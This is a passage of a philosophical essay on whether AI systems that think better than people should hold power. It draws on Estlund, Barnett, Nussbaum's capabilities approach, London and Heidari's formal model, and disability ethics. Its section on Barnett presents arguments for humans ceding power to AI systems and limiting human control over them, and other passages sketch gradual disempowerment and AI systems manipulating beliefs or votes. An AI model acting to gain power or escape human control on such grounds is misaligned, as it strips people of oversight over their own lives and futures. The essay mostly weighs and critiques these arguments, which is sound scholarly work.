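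A threshold is therefore a good reply to the claim that machines should hold power because they think better, but it doesn't protect people like Sesha well. Anyone who uses it to defend human equality against AI also needs something like Kittay's view that dignity doesn't depend on performance. Otherwise, the defence will exclude the people whom rankings by ability have harmed most.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

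In February 1809, Thomas Jefferson thanked the French bishop Henri Grégoire for a book on the literature of Black writers (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*). Jefferson wrote that whatever talent Black people had, it was "no measure of their rights", because Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people or their property. Jefferson continued to hold people in slavery, and that October, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he rejected Grégoire's claim that race has no bearing on intelligence. His point about Newton is still sound, and it doesn't depend on the dispute about talent.

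David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, develops the point into a theory of political authority. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. Elsewhere, he acknowledges that if some people know what a society ought to do, there seems to be a strong reason to give them the power to do it. But he argues that knowledge alone does not justify that power, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

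A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's greater knowledge. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs a different basis. Estlund requires a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He disqualifies views that are crazy or vicious, but not views that are merely mistaken. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, that would not entitle Catholics to rule over atheists who reasonably doubt it.

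Competence matters in this theory, because if only fairness counted, a coin toss would do as well as an election. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that qualified points of view could accept, but it does not have to be the most accurate method available. An AI system could therefore make better policy than any parliament without acquiring a right to govern.

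Estlund conjectures that no claim by some people to know better about politics would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He was writing about human experts, and AI might weaken this assumption. If an AI system correctly forecast the effects of tax laws for twenty years, doubting its next forecast would become less reasonable, though it would be easier to keep doubting its values. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argued that political decisions are usually also moral ones, and that highly educated people may share traits that distort their moral views, including some that nobody has yet thought to check for. The same worry applies to AI systems trained by a few companies.

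In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan answered that majorities also boss people around, even though they don't know better, so economists who stop voters from imposing a tariff are protecting consumers from the majority. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that he accepts that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power, but would bar uninformed and irrational people from voting. He can therefore hold that incompetence forfeits power without committing the expert/boss fallacy.

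If Brennan's argument works, it could count against human voters in a world with much better machines. But a person can do worse than a machine and still be competent. An able family doctor does not become a danger to her patients when a better diagnostic system appears, although people may come to expect more of her. Brennan's argument also concerns power over others, whereas Ana would mostly harm herself by turning down good terms from her landlord.

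Her case is closer to the doctor's. The agent is allowed to answer the landlord because she authorised it to, and its skill is a reason for her to keep authorising it. If she withdraws her permission, the agent has no authority to sign the lease, even if it is right about the lease.

### The case for letting power go

These arguments show that thinking better does not entitle machines to power, but not that people should keep all the power they have now. In a January 2025 comment on a forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued for giving some of it up. He argued that economic growth has often reduced a group's relative power, as the industrial revolution did to the aristocracy, and that few people regret that change. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy grew, and everyone else, whose lives mattered just as much, gained. In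 his view, AI systems with their own goals could likewise become more powerful than people and still trade peacefully with them, benefiting both.

Barnett added that AI systems might be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If so, some of the gains would go to machines that can feel. He argued that we let children grow up and pursue their own plans, and should let such systems do the same if they act peacefully and lawfully. He considers it more defensible to distinguish between sentient and non-sentient minds than between biological and silicon ones, and some machines may be sentient.

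Other readers asked what people could offer in trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett replied that people could live off property, as retired people live off savings, and that the law would protect them. He argued that most people don't live in fear of the rest of society, even though none of them could defend themselves against it alone. One reader objected that chimpanzees could hardly have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Another doubted that human investments would keep pace with those of AI systems.

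An invented example shows why the doubt about investments matters. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and earn 3% a year on it, AI systems own the other 10% and earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. After 34 years, the AI systems would own more than half of all wealth, although people would be 2.7 times as rich as at the start. After a century, people would be 19 times as rich but would own about 1% of the total. Barnett could point to the growth in people's wealth, and Kulveit and colleagues to their shrinking share. People would be rich but relatively disempowered, and they would stay rich only as long as the AI systems respected their property.

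The comparison with retired people is weakest on this point, because workers expect to draw a pension themselves and so have their own reasons to respect pensions. Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that states have looked after people partly because they needed them, and that a fully automated economy would remove that reason. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a future outside human control could turn out well, but he thinks it would be very hard to bring about, especially if people lost control without intending to.

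The aristocrats' loss was also different, because much of their power was over other people, and a duke who lost his privileges could still live as an equal citizen. The history supports giving up privileges, but not a citizen's share of power over the common future or a person's power over her own life.

Barnett's point about moral patients is harder to answer. If some AI systems can suffer or have plans that matter to them, keeping them under complete human control may wrong them, and human convenience doesn't justify it. Equality above a threshold would give them claims to decent treatment and perhaps to lives of their own, but no right to run people's lives, just as it gives people no right to run one another's. But none of the accounts of equality above was designed for citizens who can be copied. If every copy counted as an equal citizen, anyone who could make enough copies could outvote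 humanity within days.

### Which reasons for keeping power remain?

Equal status is not enough to justify an empowerment target. The director who moved Sesha's bedroom respected her dignity, but other people still made almost every decision in her life. AI systems could likewise treat all of humanity with great care but make decisions without asking people.

People have several reasons to keep power even if machines think better. They have authority over their own affairs because their lives are their own, and an agent acting for them gets its authority from their consent. In shared affairs, people who must live under a decision can demand a procedure they could reasonably accept, no matter how accurate the alternative is. Power is also a safeguard, because people who can refuse, leave or vote don't have to rely on the continued goodwill of whoever is stronger. This last reason would weaken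 if AI systems proved trustworthy over a long period, but the other two would not.

If machines think better than people, people can't justify keeping power by claiming that they make the best decisions. They also have no valid claim to unlimited power over AI systems that turn out to be moral patients.

Consent works as a ground for Ana because she can give it and withdraw it. Sesha may be unable to do either, at least in a way that people around her could confidently recognise, so an AI system that protected only the power to consent would not protect her.

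## Which capabilities does the capabilities approach protect, and what would it tell an AI system to do?

The capabilities approach is a theory about well-being and justice that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture as an alternative to judging people's lives by their resources or their happiness. Its key question, as Nussbaum puts it in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), is what each person is able to do and to be. The approach covers everyday opportunities as well as the power to decide. Sesha, for example, may never be able to give consent in a way that others recognise, but she can listen to music, spend time with people who love her and enjoy some privacy. An AI system that followed the approach would have to judge its effect on people by what they can now do, rather than only by what it has given them or how pleased they are.

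### From resources to real opportunities

Sen's theory starts with resources, such as an income, a bicycle or an AI assistant. How much a person can do with a resource depends on conversion factors. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns, 2017) divides these into personal, social and environmental factors. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to a healthy adult who learned to ride as a child. It gives much less to someone who never learned, to a woman whose society disapproves of women cycling, or to anyone who lives somewhere without decent roads.

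Resources and conversion factors together determine a person's capabilities, or real opportunities. Functionings are the things she actually does or is. Someone who can walk, cycle or take the bus to work has the capability for all three, and if she takes the bus, taking the bus is her functioning.

People can often change conversion factors. A man who cannot walk may be stuck at home in a town with broken pavements and no wheelchairs, but he could go where he likes if the town provided free wheelchairs, smooth roads and accessible buses. Giving everybody the same AI assistant would not give everybody the same opportunities. An assistant that communicates only in writing might help a fluent reader fight an eviction but do nothing for her neighbour, who reads poorly. Sen's theory would lead the developer to consider the neighbour's difficulty with reading, and perhaps to build a version that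 talks.

Having more options doesn't necessarily mean having a larger capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. It also gives Sen's example of a region that gets rid of malaria. The residents gain no options, and even lose the "option" of living among malarial mosquitoes, but they are freer to live lives they value.

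Sen distinguishes achieving something from being free to achieve it by comparing a person who is starving with one who is fasting. Both may be equally undernourished, and so have the same nutritional functioning, but the person who is fasting could eat and has chosen not to. An AI system that measured only calorie intake would treat the two cases as the same.

He also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of any goals she has reason to value, including goals that do nothing for her own welfare. Suppose a prisoner is fasting to protest against an unjust law. Her well-being is getting worse, though she is free to restore it by eating. As long as she can keep up the protest, she is also free to pursue her goal of getting the law repealed. If prison doctors force-feed her, her well-being improves but she loses some of her agency. An AI system that maximised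 only her well-being would recommend force-feeding.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

People often adjust what they want to what they can expect to get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Sen's examples include beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and housewives who have come to terms with their situation. A very sick person may sincerely say her health is fine. Sen concluded that measures of happiness or satisfied desire can hide severe deprivation, so anyone assessing how well a person's life is going also has to look at the person's circumstances.

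People who have learned to expect little may rate poor help highly, which is a problem for AI developers who train assistants on users' ratings. Suppose two tenants have mould on their walls, and an assistant only advises them to open the windows. One tenant expects landlords to carry out repairs and gives the advice a low rating. The other has lived in damp flats all her life and gives it full marks. If the developer trains the assistant purely to maximise ratings, and the assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart, it will learn to help the first tenant claim repairs and to tell the second to open her windows.

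The contented tenant's expectations were low before she used the assistant, so nobody has manipulated her. Mitelut and colleagues describe a different process, in which a system's own advice narrows what people want. The two could reinforce each other, since someone who keeps getting less may learn to expect less.

Adaptive preferences are a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone, but they don't justify ignoring it. A system that dismissed every contented user as a victim of low expectations would be insulting and often wrong. It would also need some other basis for deciding what each user lacks. It would be easier for the assistant in the example to tell the contented tenant that her landlord may have to treat the mould, offer to write the letter, and leave the decision to her. If she still prefers to open the windows, that choice is much better evidence of what she wants than her original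 rating.

### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Somebody has to decide which capabilities deserve protection, because the concept itself covers good and bad ones. Robeyns points out that in a country that never punishes rape, men effectively have the capability to rape, and no government should protect that. Other capabilities are harmless but trivial. Nussbaum mentions being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. She selects the freedoms that are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity, and she arrives at ten:

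1. Life: having the chance to reach a normal old age.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with the help of an adequate education and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude or justified anger, without fear blighting one's emotional development.
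6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to plan it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect and equal dignity.
8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and being able to own property and seek work on an equal basis with others.

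In Nussbaum's view, a just society brings every citizen above an ample threshold on all ten capabilities. A government can't make up for a shortage of one by supplying more of another, so a well-fed citizen still has a complaint if the state suppresses her religion. Each nation sets the exact thresholds, within limits. Some capabilities must be provided equally. Giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult however much influence those votes carried, whereas decent housing for everyone may be enough even if some houses are better than others. Her theory doesn't settle what to do about other inequalities above the thresholds.

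Sometimes a society can't get everyone above every threshold. Poor parents in parts of India have kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. Nussbaum regards this as a tragic choice, in which every course wrongs somebody, and she thinks the right response is to look for a change that would end the conflict. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to families than the lost wages. An AI planning system maximising a single score would weigh schooling against income and recommend the option with the higher total. A system that followed Nussbaum would report that both options leave someone below a threshold and look for a change like the school meal.

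Nussbaum also distinguishes internal from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are a person's developed abilities, such as political skill or self-confidence. Combined capabilities are those abilities plus the social, political and economic conditions for using them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under a government that jails its critics has the internal capability without the combined one. An AI system that filtered a person's political posts would likewise damage only her combined capability, and her score on a debating test would not change. Nussbaum notes that the distinction isn't sharp, because people usually acquire an internal capability by using it and may lose it if they have no chance to use it.

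The thresholds concern what people are able to do, and adults may choose not to do it. Nussbaum and Sen both think governments should make sure people can live healthily rather than make them do so. Nussbaum makes an exception for dignity, because she thinks a government should treat people with respect whether or not they choose it. She also accepts that society may require children to do some things, such as go to school, so that they have real choices as adults.

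Practical reason and affiliation have a special role, because they shape how people should be able to enjoy the other eight capabilities. Nussbaum says people who are well nourished but have no say in planning their own health and nutrition "are being taken care of the way we take care of infants." An AI system that arranged excellent meals, exercise and medicine for a man without consulting him would therefore fail him on health as well as practical reason. If it kept him healthy by sharing his medical details with his whole family, it would fail to respect affiliation, which for Nussbaum includes protecting people's privacy.

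### Who should write the list?

Sen has declined to write a list of this kind. He accepts that some basic capabilities, such as minimally adequate nutrition, shelter, health and education, are urgent and fairly easy to agree on. Beyond that, he argues that the people concerned should decide what matters through public reasoning and democratic procedures. In his view, a philosopher who fixed the list for them would ignore democracy and the values they might come to hold.

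Public reasoning doesn't have to produce complete agreement. Suppose four citizens think that a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four should still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two units of literacy and one of health. Even the citizen who values literacy most would score the first package at 2.5 and the second at 2.

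Nussbaum thinks Sen's reluctance to give a list of capabilities makes sense for comparing how well people live in different countries, but not for a theory of justice. Freedoms conflict, so a society that wants to restrict racist speech has to decide which ones matter more. She offers her list as a proposal for citizens to debate and for courts and legislatures to make more specific. Critics doubt how open the proposal is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Okin was suspicious of a list that hardly changed during years of cross-cultural discussion, and Frances Stewart complained that it reflects the values of a typical American liberal. Nussbaum defends the content of the list but leaves citizens to decide democratically whether to adopt it.

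The question of who decides is even harder for AI. Voters can replace a legislature that adopts a bad list, but people around the world who use a company's AI assistant would have no vote on a list the company built into it. Leaving the list out wouldn't solve this, because the company's training data and tests would still favour some capabilities over others. Sen's position is therefore a good argument for choosing the list through a public process, and Nussbaum's is a good argument for starting that process with a draft.

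Robeyns has proposed rules for drawing up lists of capabilities, which include stating the list openly, explaining the method, and writing down the ideal list before cutting it to what researchers can measure. The last rule seems especially useful for AI developers. A system's logs record payments and appointments far better than friendship or play, so a developer who started from the logs might never notice that friendship and play were missing from the list.

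### A formal model of help and harm

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the approach into a mathematical model of how an AI system changes a person's options. The combination of functionings she achieves, b = f(x; s, c), depends on the resources she can obtain (x), how she uses them (f), her characteristics (c), and the conditions of her society (s). She can choose her resources and how to use them, but she can't change her characteristics or her society at the moment of choosing. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all combinations she could reach.

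London and Heidari then judge these combinations by two standards. The first is a set of minimum levels for fundamental capabilities, such as those on Nussbaum's list. The combinations that meet every minimum make up the person's "real freedom", Q*. The second is how she rates each combination on each of her goals in life, based on her considered values. They don't add up these ratings, because many people deny that everything in their lives can be measured on one scale. A combination is among her best life plans if no available alternative is at least as good for all her goals and better for at least one.

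An AI system may affect a person only if it leaves her at least one combination that satisfies all the minimum levels. For each of her best life plans, it must also leave her an option at least as good for every one of her goals.

Suppose a retired teacher rates possible weeks by how much they offer her for painting and for family. She can have a week rated 5 for painting and 2 for family, one rated 3 and 4, or one rated 2 and 2. The 2-and-2 week is no better than the others in any respect, so it isn't among her best plans. Her care home's AI system then rearranges the timetable so that she can have a week rated 9 for painting and 3 for family, but no longer the one rated 3 and 4. Her highest total rises from 7 to 12, but the change is impermissible because no remaining week gives her a 4 for family. If the system offered her the new week and let her keep all the old ones, the change would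 be permissible.

London and Heidari also separate trivial benefits from important ones. A smart speaker that plays music on command benefits its owner weakly, because it lets her do something new that she likes. They reserve "assistance" for systems that improve someone's access to the fundamental capabilities or her ability to pursue her best life plans. A meal planner that helps an older man in early cognitive decline keep shopping and cooking for himself would qualify. They also distinguish considered values from passing preferences. A quick thumbs-up may reflect only a passing preference, which gives developers another reason to be careful with ratings.

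They define several ways of wronging people by what happens to their options:

- Coercion uses force, or a threat to make someone worse off, to restrict her choices without any right to do so. A dominant recruitment site might do this by demanding sensitive data from anyone who wants to see job openings.
- Deception shapes the information she receives so that she chooses what the deceiver prefers. It might hide an option or misrepresent what she is able to do.
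- Domination gives someone enough power over her information or circumstances that she does what he wants, whether or not it suits her values.
- Paternalism limits her freedom for her own good.

London and Heidari also discuss exploitation, where someone steers her choices for his own or a third party's material gain.

London and Heidari accept that paternalism is sometimes justified. In their example, a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he meant to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is a small burden compared with going the wrong way. All four conditions have to hold. An AI agent can usually send its user a message, so it could seldom justify overriding her on these grounds.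 Blocking a payment to a fraudster might be an exception if the money would be gone within seconds. London and Heidari also accept restrictions people set for themselves in advance, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

The model's two standards compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a system respected only a person's own values, it could exploit her having learned to expect little, but the minimum levels don't fall when her expectations do. Respecting her values is meant to prevent the system from running her life for her, which it could do if it enforced only the minimum levels. The combination gives less protection to people already above those levels. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work. A system that gradually persuaded the teacher to stop caring about her family could then remove the week she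 used to prefer without breaking either condition.

Unused power is also hard to capture with a before-and-after comparison. A company that could cut off its users at any time, but never does, has not removed any of their options, yet it already dominates them in Pettit's sense. London and Heidari do warn that once someone relies on a system for important parts of her life, any fault in it can seriously harm her.

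### Auditing an AI system for its effect on capabilities

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) focuses on conversion factors, which are the things people need in order to benefit from a tool. Ratti and Graves would judge an AI tool by its effect on Nussbaum's central capabilities, which depends on whether users have the conversion factors the tool requires. Auditors should therefore find out what those factors are and how the tool's data and design account for them.

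They illustrate this with a widely used American algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness among people who can get to a doctor and pay for one. But sick people without good access to care also have low spending, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Its designers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access, and because of that assumption the algorithm would fail the patients who most needed help even if its calculations were correct.

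Ratti and Graves propose an audit in four steps. First, the developers document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

In an imagined case, a company uses AI to choose which diabetes patients will receive special meals. The auditors might notice that the plan assumes every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which excludes some homeless people. They might also find that the developers trained the tool on clean digital records and left out scanned ones, which may come more often from clinics in poor areas. They would also ask whether patients have any say in what they eat, since Ratti and Graves define the capability for health partly as the ability to take charge of one's own health. The case shows what such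 an audit would look for, but not whether these audits lead to better tools.

London and Heidari's model is better for judging how a system affects one person whose situation is already known. Ratti and Graves's audit is more useful earlier, when designers make assumptions about thousands of people they will never meet. Neither gives an AI agent a rule it could simply follow while handling someone's letters.

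### Could a machine follow the list?

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an objective that a machine can calculate from its model of how the world works. They object that London and Heidari's approach needs a list of fundamental capabilities, which is difficult to compile, and that applying it takes a deep understanding of meaning. A machine can tell whether a door is locked by working out which movements are possible. Deciding whether a robot's daily visit counts as affiliation, or whether a benefits form humiliates the people who fill it in, requires understanding what the visit or the form means to the people involved. Heitzig and Potham would instead measure how many possible goals each person could reach, and how reliably, without deciding which goals matter.

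Defenders of the list can admit that it is hard to compile and still deny that doing without one is neutral. Heitzig and Potham's measure weights every goal in its set equally, so the ability to reach a trivial goal adds as much to someone's power as the ability to reach an important one just as reliably. In the main version, somebody also has to specify the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about human goals, which would make the measure rely again on some understanding of meaning.

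Doing without a list may cause other problems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which studies measures of this kind, warns that a system maximising them might strategically manipulate people's beliefs. Nussbaum's list at least gives a clear reason to count this as a harm, since people can't plan their lives critically using beliefs that someone has planted.

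The objection that an AI system needs understanding is also weaker for very capable systems. A system that outperformed people on every cognitive test would understand "humiliation" well enough to pass any exam on it. It would be harder to ensure that the system applied the word as people do when a looser reading would make its job easier. To track all ten capabilities, the system would also have to monitor each user's health, friendships and politics, and some critics already find it invasive when researchers collect such details.

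Another reply is that people should apply the list themselves. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend their model for automatic use, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties with it. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) similarly separates judging a system's goals and results by outside standards from building ethical commitments into its data and models. Having people apply the list answers Heitzig and Potham's objection, but it means giving up on having a machine optimise the list. The system would still need simpler instructions for everyday decisions. One might be to stop and consult the user before any action that could close off one of the ten capabilities for her, and otherwise to help her with what she is trying to do.

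Ana still has most of the ten capabilities. Her life, health and bodily integrity are at least as secure as before, and the check-up probably helped. She can read, fall in love, play cards and walk in the woods, perhaps with more time for all of it, and she keeps her vote and her property. Affiliation is safe too, unless the agent has begun answering her friends' letters. It is less clear whether she keeps practical reason. Nussbaum requires only that Ana be able to plan her life, so handing over her bills to make time for other things can be an exercise of practical reason, provided she still sets the aims and understands enough to change them. If she merely approves whatever the agent has done, she is closer to people whom others feed well but never consult. Her control over her money is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the company that runs the agent and on her ability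 to switch the agent off, which may become harder every year if her unused skills fade. When the landlord proposes new terms, the agent should therefore explain them and ask Ana what she wants, unless she has already told it which terms she would accept.

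## Does a list of central capabilities leave out some disabled people?

The capabilities approach won praise for treating disability as a difference in conversion factors, which can give two people with the same income very different opportunities. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, used this point against John Rawls, who imagined rough equals agreeing on terms of justice for their mutual advantage and compared their positions by income and wealth. She pointed out that needs vary among all people. For example, pregnant women need more nutrients than other adults, and many people need intensive care at some stage of life.

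Nussbaum's own list creates a different problem because some of its ten central capabilities are powers of mind, such as practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life. A town can build ramps, but no known support would enable Kittay's daughter Sesha to plan her life. Nussbaum also says that a life needs these ten capabilities to be worthy of human dignity. Together, these claims seem to imply that Sesha's life is not worthy of human dignity, which Nussbaum firmly denies.

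### One list and a species norm

Nussbaum's answer starts from a different idea of dignity than Kant's, which contrasts the rational person with the animal and underlies Rawls's account of citizens. She follows Aristotle in treating reasoning as one of the things a certain kind of animal does. In her view, living with others matters just as much, and needing care is part of human dignity. Sesha hugs the people who look after her and dances with joy to music she loves. Nussbaum counts this as reciprocity, although it probably would not qualify under Rawls's theory. For Nussbaum, lacking a capability on the list gives Sesha a claim on society and does not reduce her worth.

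She therefore insists on the same list for everyone, even people who cannot reach the same level of functioning. One reason is that a shared list marks people with cognitive disabilities as full citizens. Treating them that way changed American schools, which had long turned away many children with cognitive disabilities as uneducable or too expensive. A shorter list for disabled children would have given the schools an excuse to keep excluding them. In *Mills v. Board of Education* (1972), a federal court ruled that a shortage of money could not fall more heavily on these children than on others, and Congress later gave them an enforceable right to suitable schooling, with a written plan for each child.

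The shared list also measures Sesha against a species norm, meaning what human beings can typically do. Nussbaum writes that Sesha's capabilities are "tragically out of step" with those of most other people, whereas a happy chimpanzee is flourishing in its own way. The university lecture notes *Martha Nussbaum* summarise her reason for using the norm, which is that Sesha will live, and flourish or not, in a human community. Lacking language is harder for a person than for a chimpanzee among other chimpanzees, because the people around her use it to arrange nearly everything.

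Nussbaum went further in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the book that grew out of these lectures. She thought nearly everyone could perform the central functionings if public spaces were properly designed. Where redesign was not enough, as with Sesha, she thought society could cure the condition if a cure existed, because it is good for a human being to be able to function in these ways. She did not decide whether this also applied to Down syndrome, blindness or deafness.

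Because the species norm compares people with other people, better AI performance doesn't by itself put anyone below it. But the norm could change if nearly everybody came to negotiate leases through AI agents and landlords began writing leases that only agents could follow. A tenant without an agent would then be as far below the norm as someone who can't read is today. She would have a claim to an agent's help, but it would be much odder to conclude that her life had become less dignified.

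### What the list assumes

Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care*, finds theories like Nussbaum's richer than other accounts of dignity, but objects that they still assume people can act on the opportunities a society provides. Some disabled people gain certain capabilities only when they can depend on others for care, so care helps create those capabilities rather than only removing obstacles to opportunities they already had.

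Nussbaum can accept much of this. She thinks care should support all ten capabilities, so she doesn't list it as an eleventh. The disagreement about the norm is harder to settle. If dignity doesn't depend on performance, as Kittay holds, a list of things people can do may be a good guide to what society should offer Sesha, but it's a poor description of what gives her life dignity.

*Disability and the Social Contract* (Silvers and Stein, 2008), a review of *Frontiers of Justice*, describes the book's proposal to bring three neglected groups within the scope of justice: disabled people, animals and economically underdeveloped nations. A theory can include people and still put them in a subordinate position. Most disabled people can argue for their own interests, and a theory that includes them mainly as people whose needs others must recognise could make it easy to overlook what they say.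 An AI developer could make the same mistake by using the list to judge what a disabled user needs without asking the user.

### When someone else exercises the capability

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says that people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, though a surrogate may have to exercise some of them. She calls a person's own developed abilities internal capabilities, and the surrogate may even supply part of these if the person can't become able enough to choose. Her example is a guardian who votes on behalf of someone unable to make any choice. She excludes only people incapable of any active striving, such as someone in a permanent vegetative state.

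One argument for letting a guardian fill in Sesha's ballot is that if she has no vote, politicians can ignore her and the law treats her as less than a full member. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) connects the proposal with the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that "one citizen/one vote" does for politics what the rule against exclusion and degradation does for welfare. But her guardian would then fill in two ballots. Michael Bérubé's reply to Nussbaum, *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009), observes that her emphasis on guardians challenges disability studies, which has stressed disabled people's right to represent themselves and concentrated on physical disability. Self-representation offers little to people who can't communicate a political choice, but surrogates are a danger to those who could if anybody took the time to ask.

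Nussbaum had earlier rejected a similar proposal for repairing Rawls's theory, in which the people who agree on society's principles would act as trustees for those who can't take part. She objected that disabled people would then deserve respect only because somebody else cared about them. The guardian she proposes for Sesha is different, because the vote belongs to Sesha and the guardian only casts it. But Nussbaum also defines a capability as an opportunity to select, and Sesha selects nothing when her guardian votes. The arrangement keeps Sesha's place among the citizens and, if the guardian votes with her in mind, gives her interests some weight. Both are worth having, but calling them an opportunity to select is misleading.

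Suppose the law allowed Ana's AI agent to vote for her. It compares her views on rents and hospitals with every manifesto and picks a candidate who suits her better than the one she would have picked. Like Sesha, Ana would still be on the electoral register, and her interests would still carry the same weight. But she would no longer be making a choice that she is able to make. A surrogate can give something to a person who would otherwise go without it, but that doesn't justify counting a capability as preserved when a surrogate replaces a choice the person could have made.

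Ana can still delegate tasks that she is able to take back, such as paying her bills. Nussbaum concedes that a surrogate may supply what is missing when someone can't develop sufficient ability to choose. This would cause trouble if a developer stretched "sufficient" to mean "as good as the best available decision-maker", because no human being would meet that standard once machines outperformed everyone. An AI system could then run every part of people's lives and report that all ten capabilities were intact. The standard has to be one that better machines can't raise, such as whether the person can show a preference between options after someone explains them.

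The number of people each guardian acts for also matters. Families act as guardians for one or two people each, and different families disagree about politics. A single AI model could vote on behalf of a million people. If a slight bias changed its vote in 2% of cases, always in favour of the same party, that party would gain 20,000 votes.

Kittay's observation about care suggests a better use for the same technology. An agent that reads the ballot aloud, answers a woman's questions and marks her choice could give her a capability she has never had. The capability would be hers even though she depended completely on the agent. Kittay also warns that carers have power over intimate details of the lives of people who need care, which can be oppressive when it turns a disabled person into a supplicant. A machine that never gets tired or resentful might be easier to ask for help, but the company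 that can switch it off would still have power over the person who depends on it.

### Protecting control instead of functioning

Nussbaum hopes that people with very different ideas of a good life could accept her list for political purposes. *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009) argues that her way of including people with severe cognitive impairments doesn't adequately meet the liberal principle of justification, which is roughly that citizens should be able to accept the principles they live under. Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017) finds a related problem among people who can speak for themselves.

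Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and Begon compares how a celibate monk and an asexual person would view that item. The monk has these opportunities and turns them down, so he can accept the list. An asexual person who never feels sexual desire can't have them, and may still think her life is going well. To accept the list, she would have to agree that her life lacks something every dignified life needs. Nussbaum must either remove the item, which matters greatly to many people, or leave the asexual person out of the agreement. Begon makes the same argument about autistic people and affiliation, which Nussbaum describes partly as being able to imagine another person's situation. That example is weaker, since autistic people differ widely and many form close attachments.

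Making a cure optional doesn't solve the problem. Begon doesn't object to making treatments available, but she objects to justifying them by saying that people need the chance to be rid of their condition before they can live with dignity. That justification would publicly rank people with the condition beneath others, which Nussbaum herself opposes and calls "expressive subordination".

Begon would keep the areas of life on the list but change what the list protects in each. A capability would be the real opportunity to control that area of life and to function there however one chooses, rather than the chance to perform or decline a particular functioning. The monk and the asexual person can both agree that people should control their own sexual lives.

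For example, suppose a deaf professor asks her university for help with teaching. If the university protects hearing and speaking, it might offer a cochlear implant, or an AI system that captions her students' questions and reads her answers aloud in a synthetic voice. If she refuses both, the university can say it has done its part, because she had the opportunity to hear and speak. If the university instead protects her control over communication, it has to find out how she wants to communicate. She may like the captions, or she may prefer to lecture in sign language with an interpreter she has worked with for years. She would have a claim to support for either, but not to the same amount in cash to spend on something unrelated, such as a violin.

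Nussbaum could reply that her list also covers affiliation and working on equal terms with others, and that these already justify paying for the interpreter. In practice the two versions would often lead to funding the same things. The choice between them would matter more when training an AI system. A system trained to protect hearing and speech would count the words the professor understood and produced, and so would keep steering her towards the captions. One trained to protect control would count a slower lecture as a success if it went the way she wanted.

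Begon accepts that people would use this control in ways that many find harmful, including having a healthy limb removed. More importantly for Ana, Begon also thinks people may choose a life in which they exercise very little control, and needn't preserve their autonomy for later. Ana could therefore hand everything to her agent permanently. Begon reports that Nussbaum is much more willing to interfere when adults want to give up a major capability permanently.

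Nussbaum's position would protect Ana better in ten years' time, but it shows less respect than Begon's for what she wants today. An AI agent could avoid most of this conflict by accepting any task Ana gives it while making sure she can take the task back. She would lose only the option of handing over a task irrevocably, which few people have a good reason to want.

### People who cannot express a choice

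Nearly all of Begon's examples concern people who can say what they want, and Sesha appears only in a footnote. She can control some things, because she shows which music she enjoys and whose company she likes, and carers can respond. But she can't express a choice about an operation or an election, and it isn't clear what it would mean for her to have the capability to control those areas.

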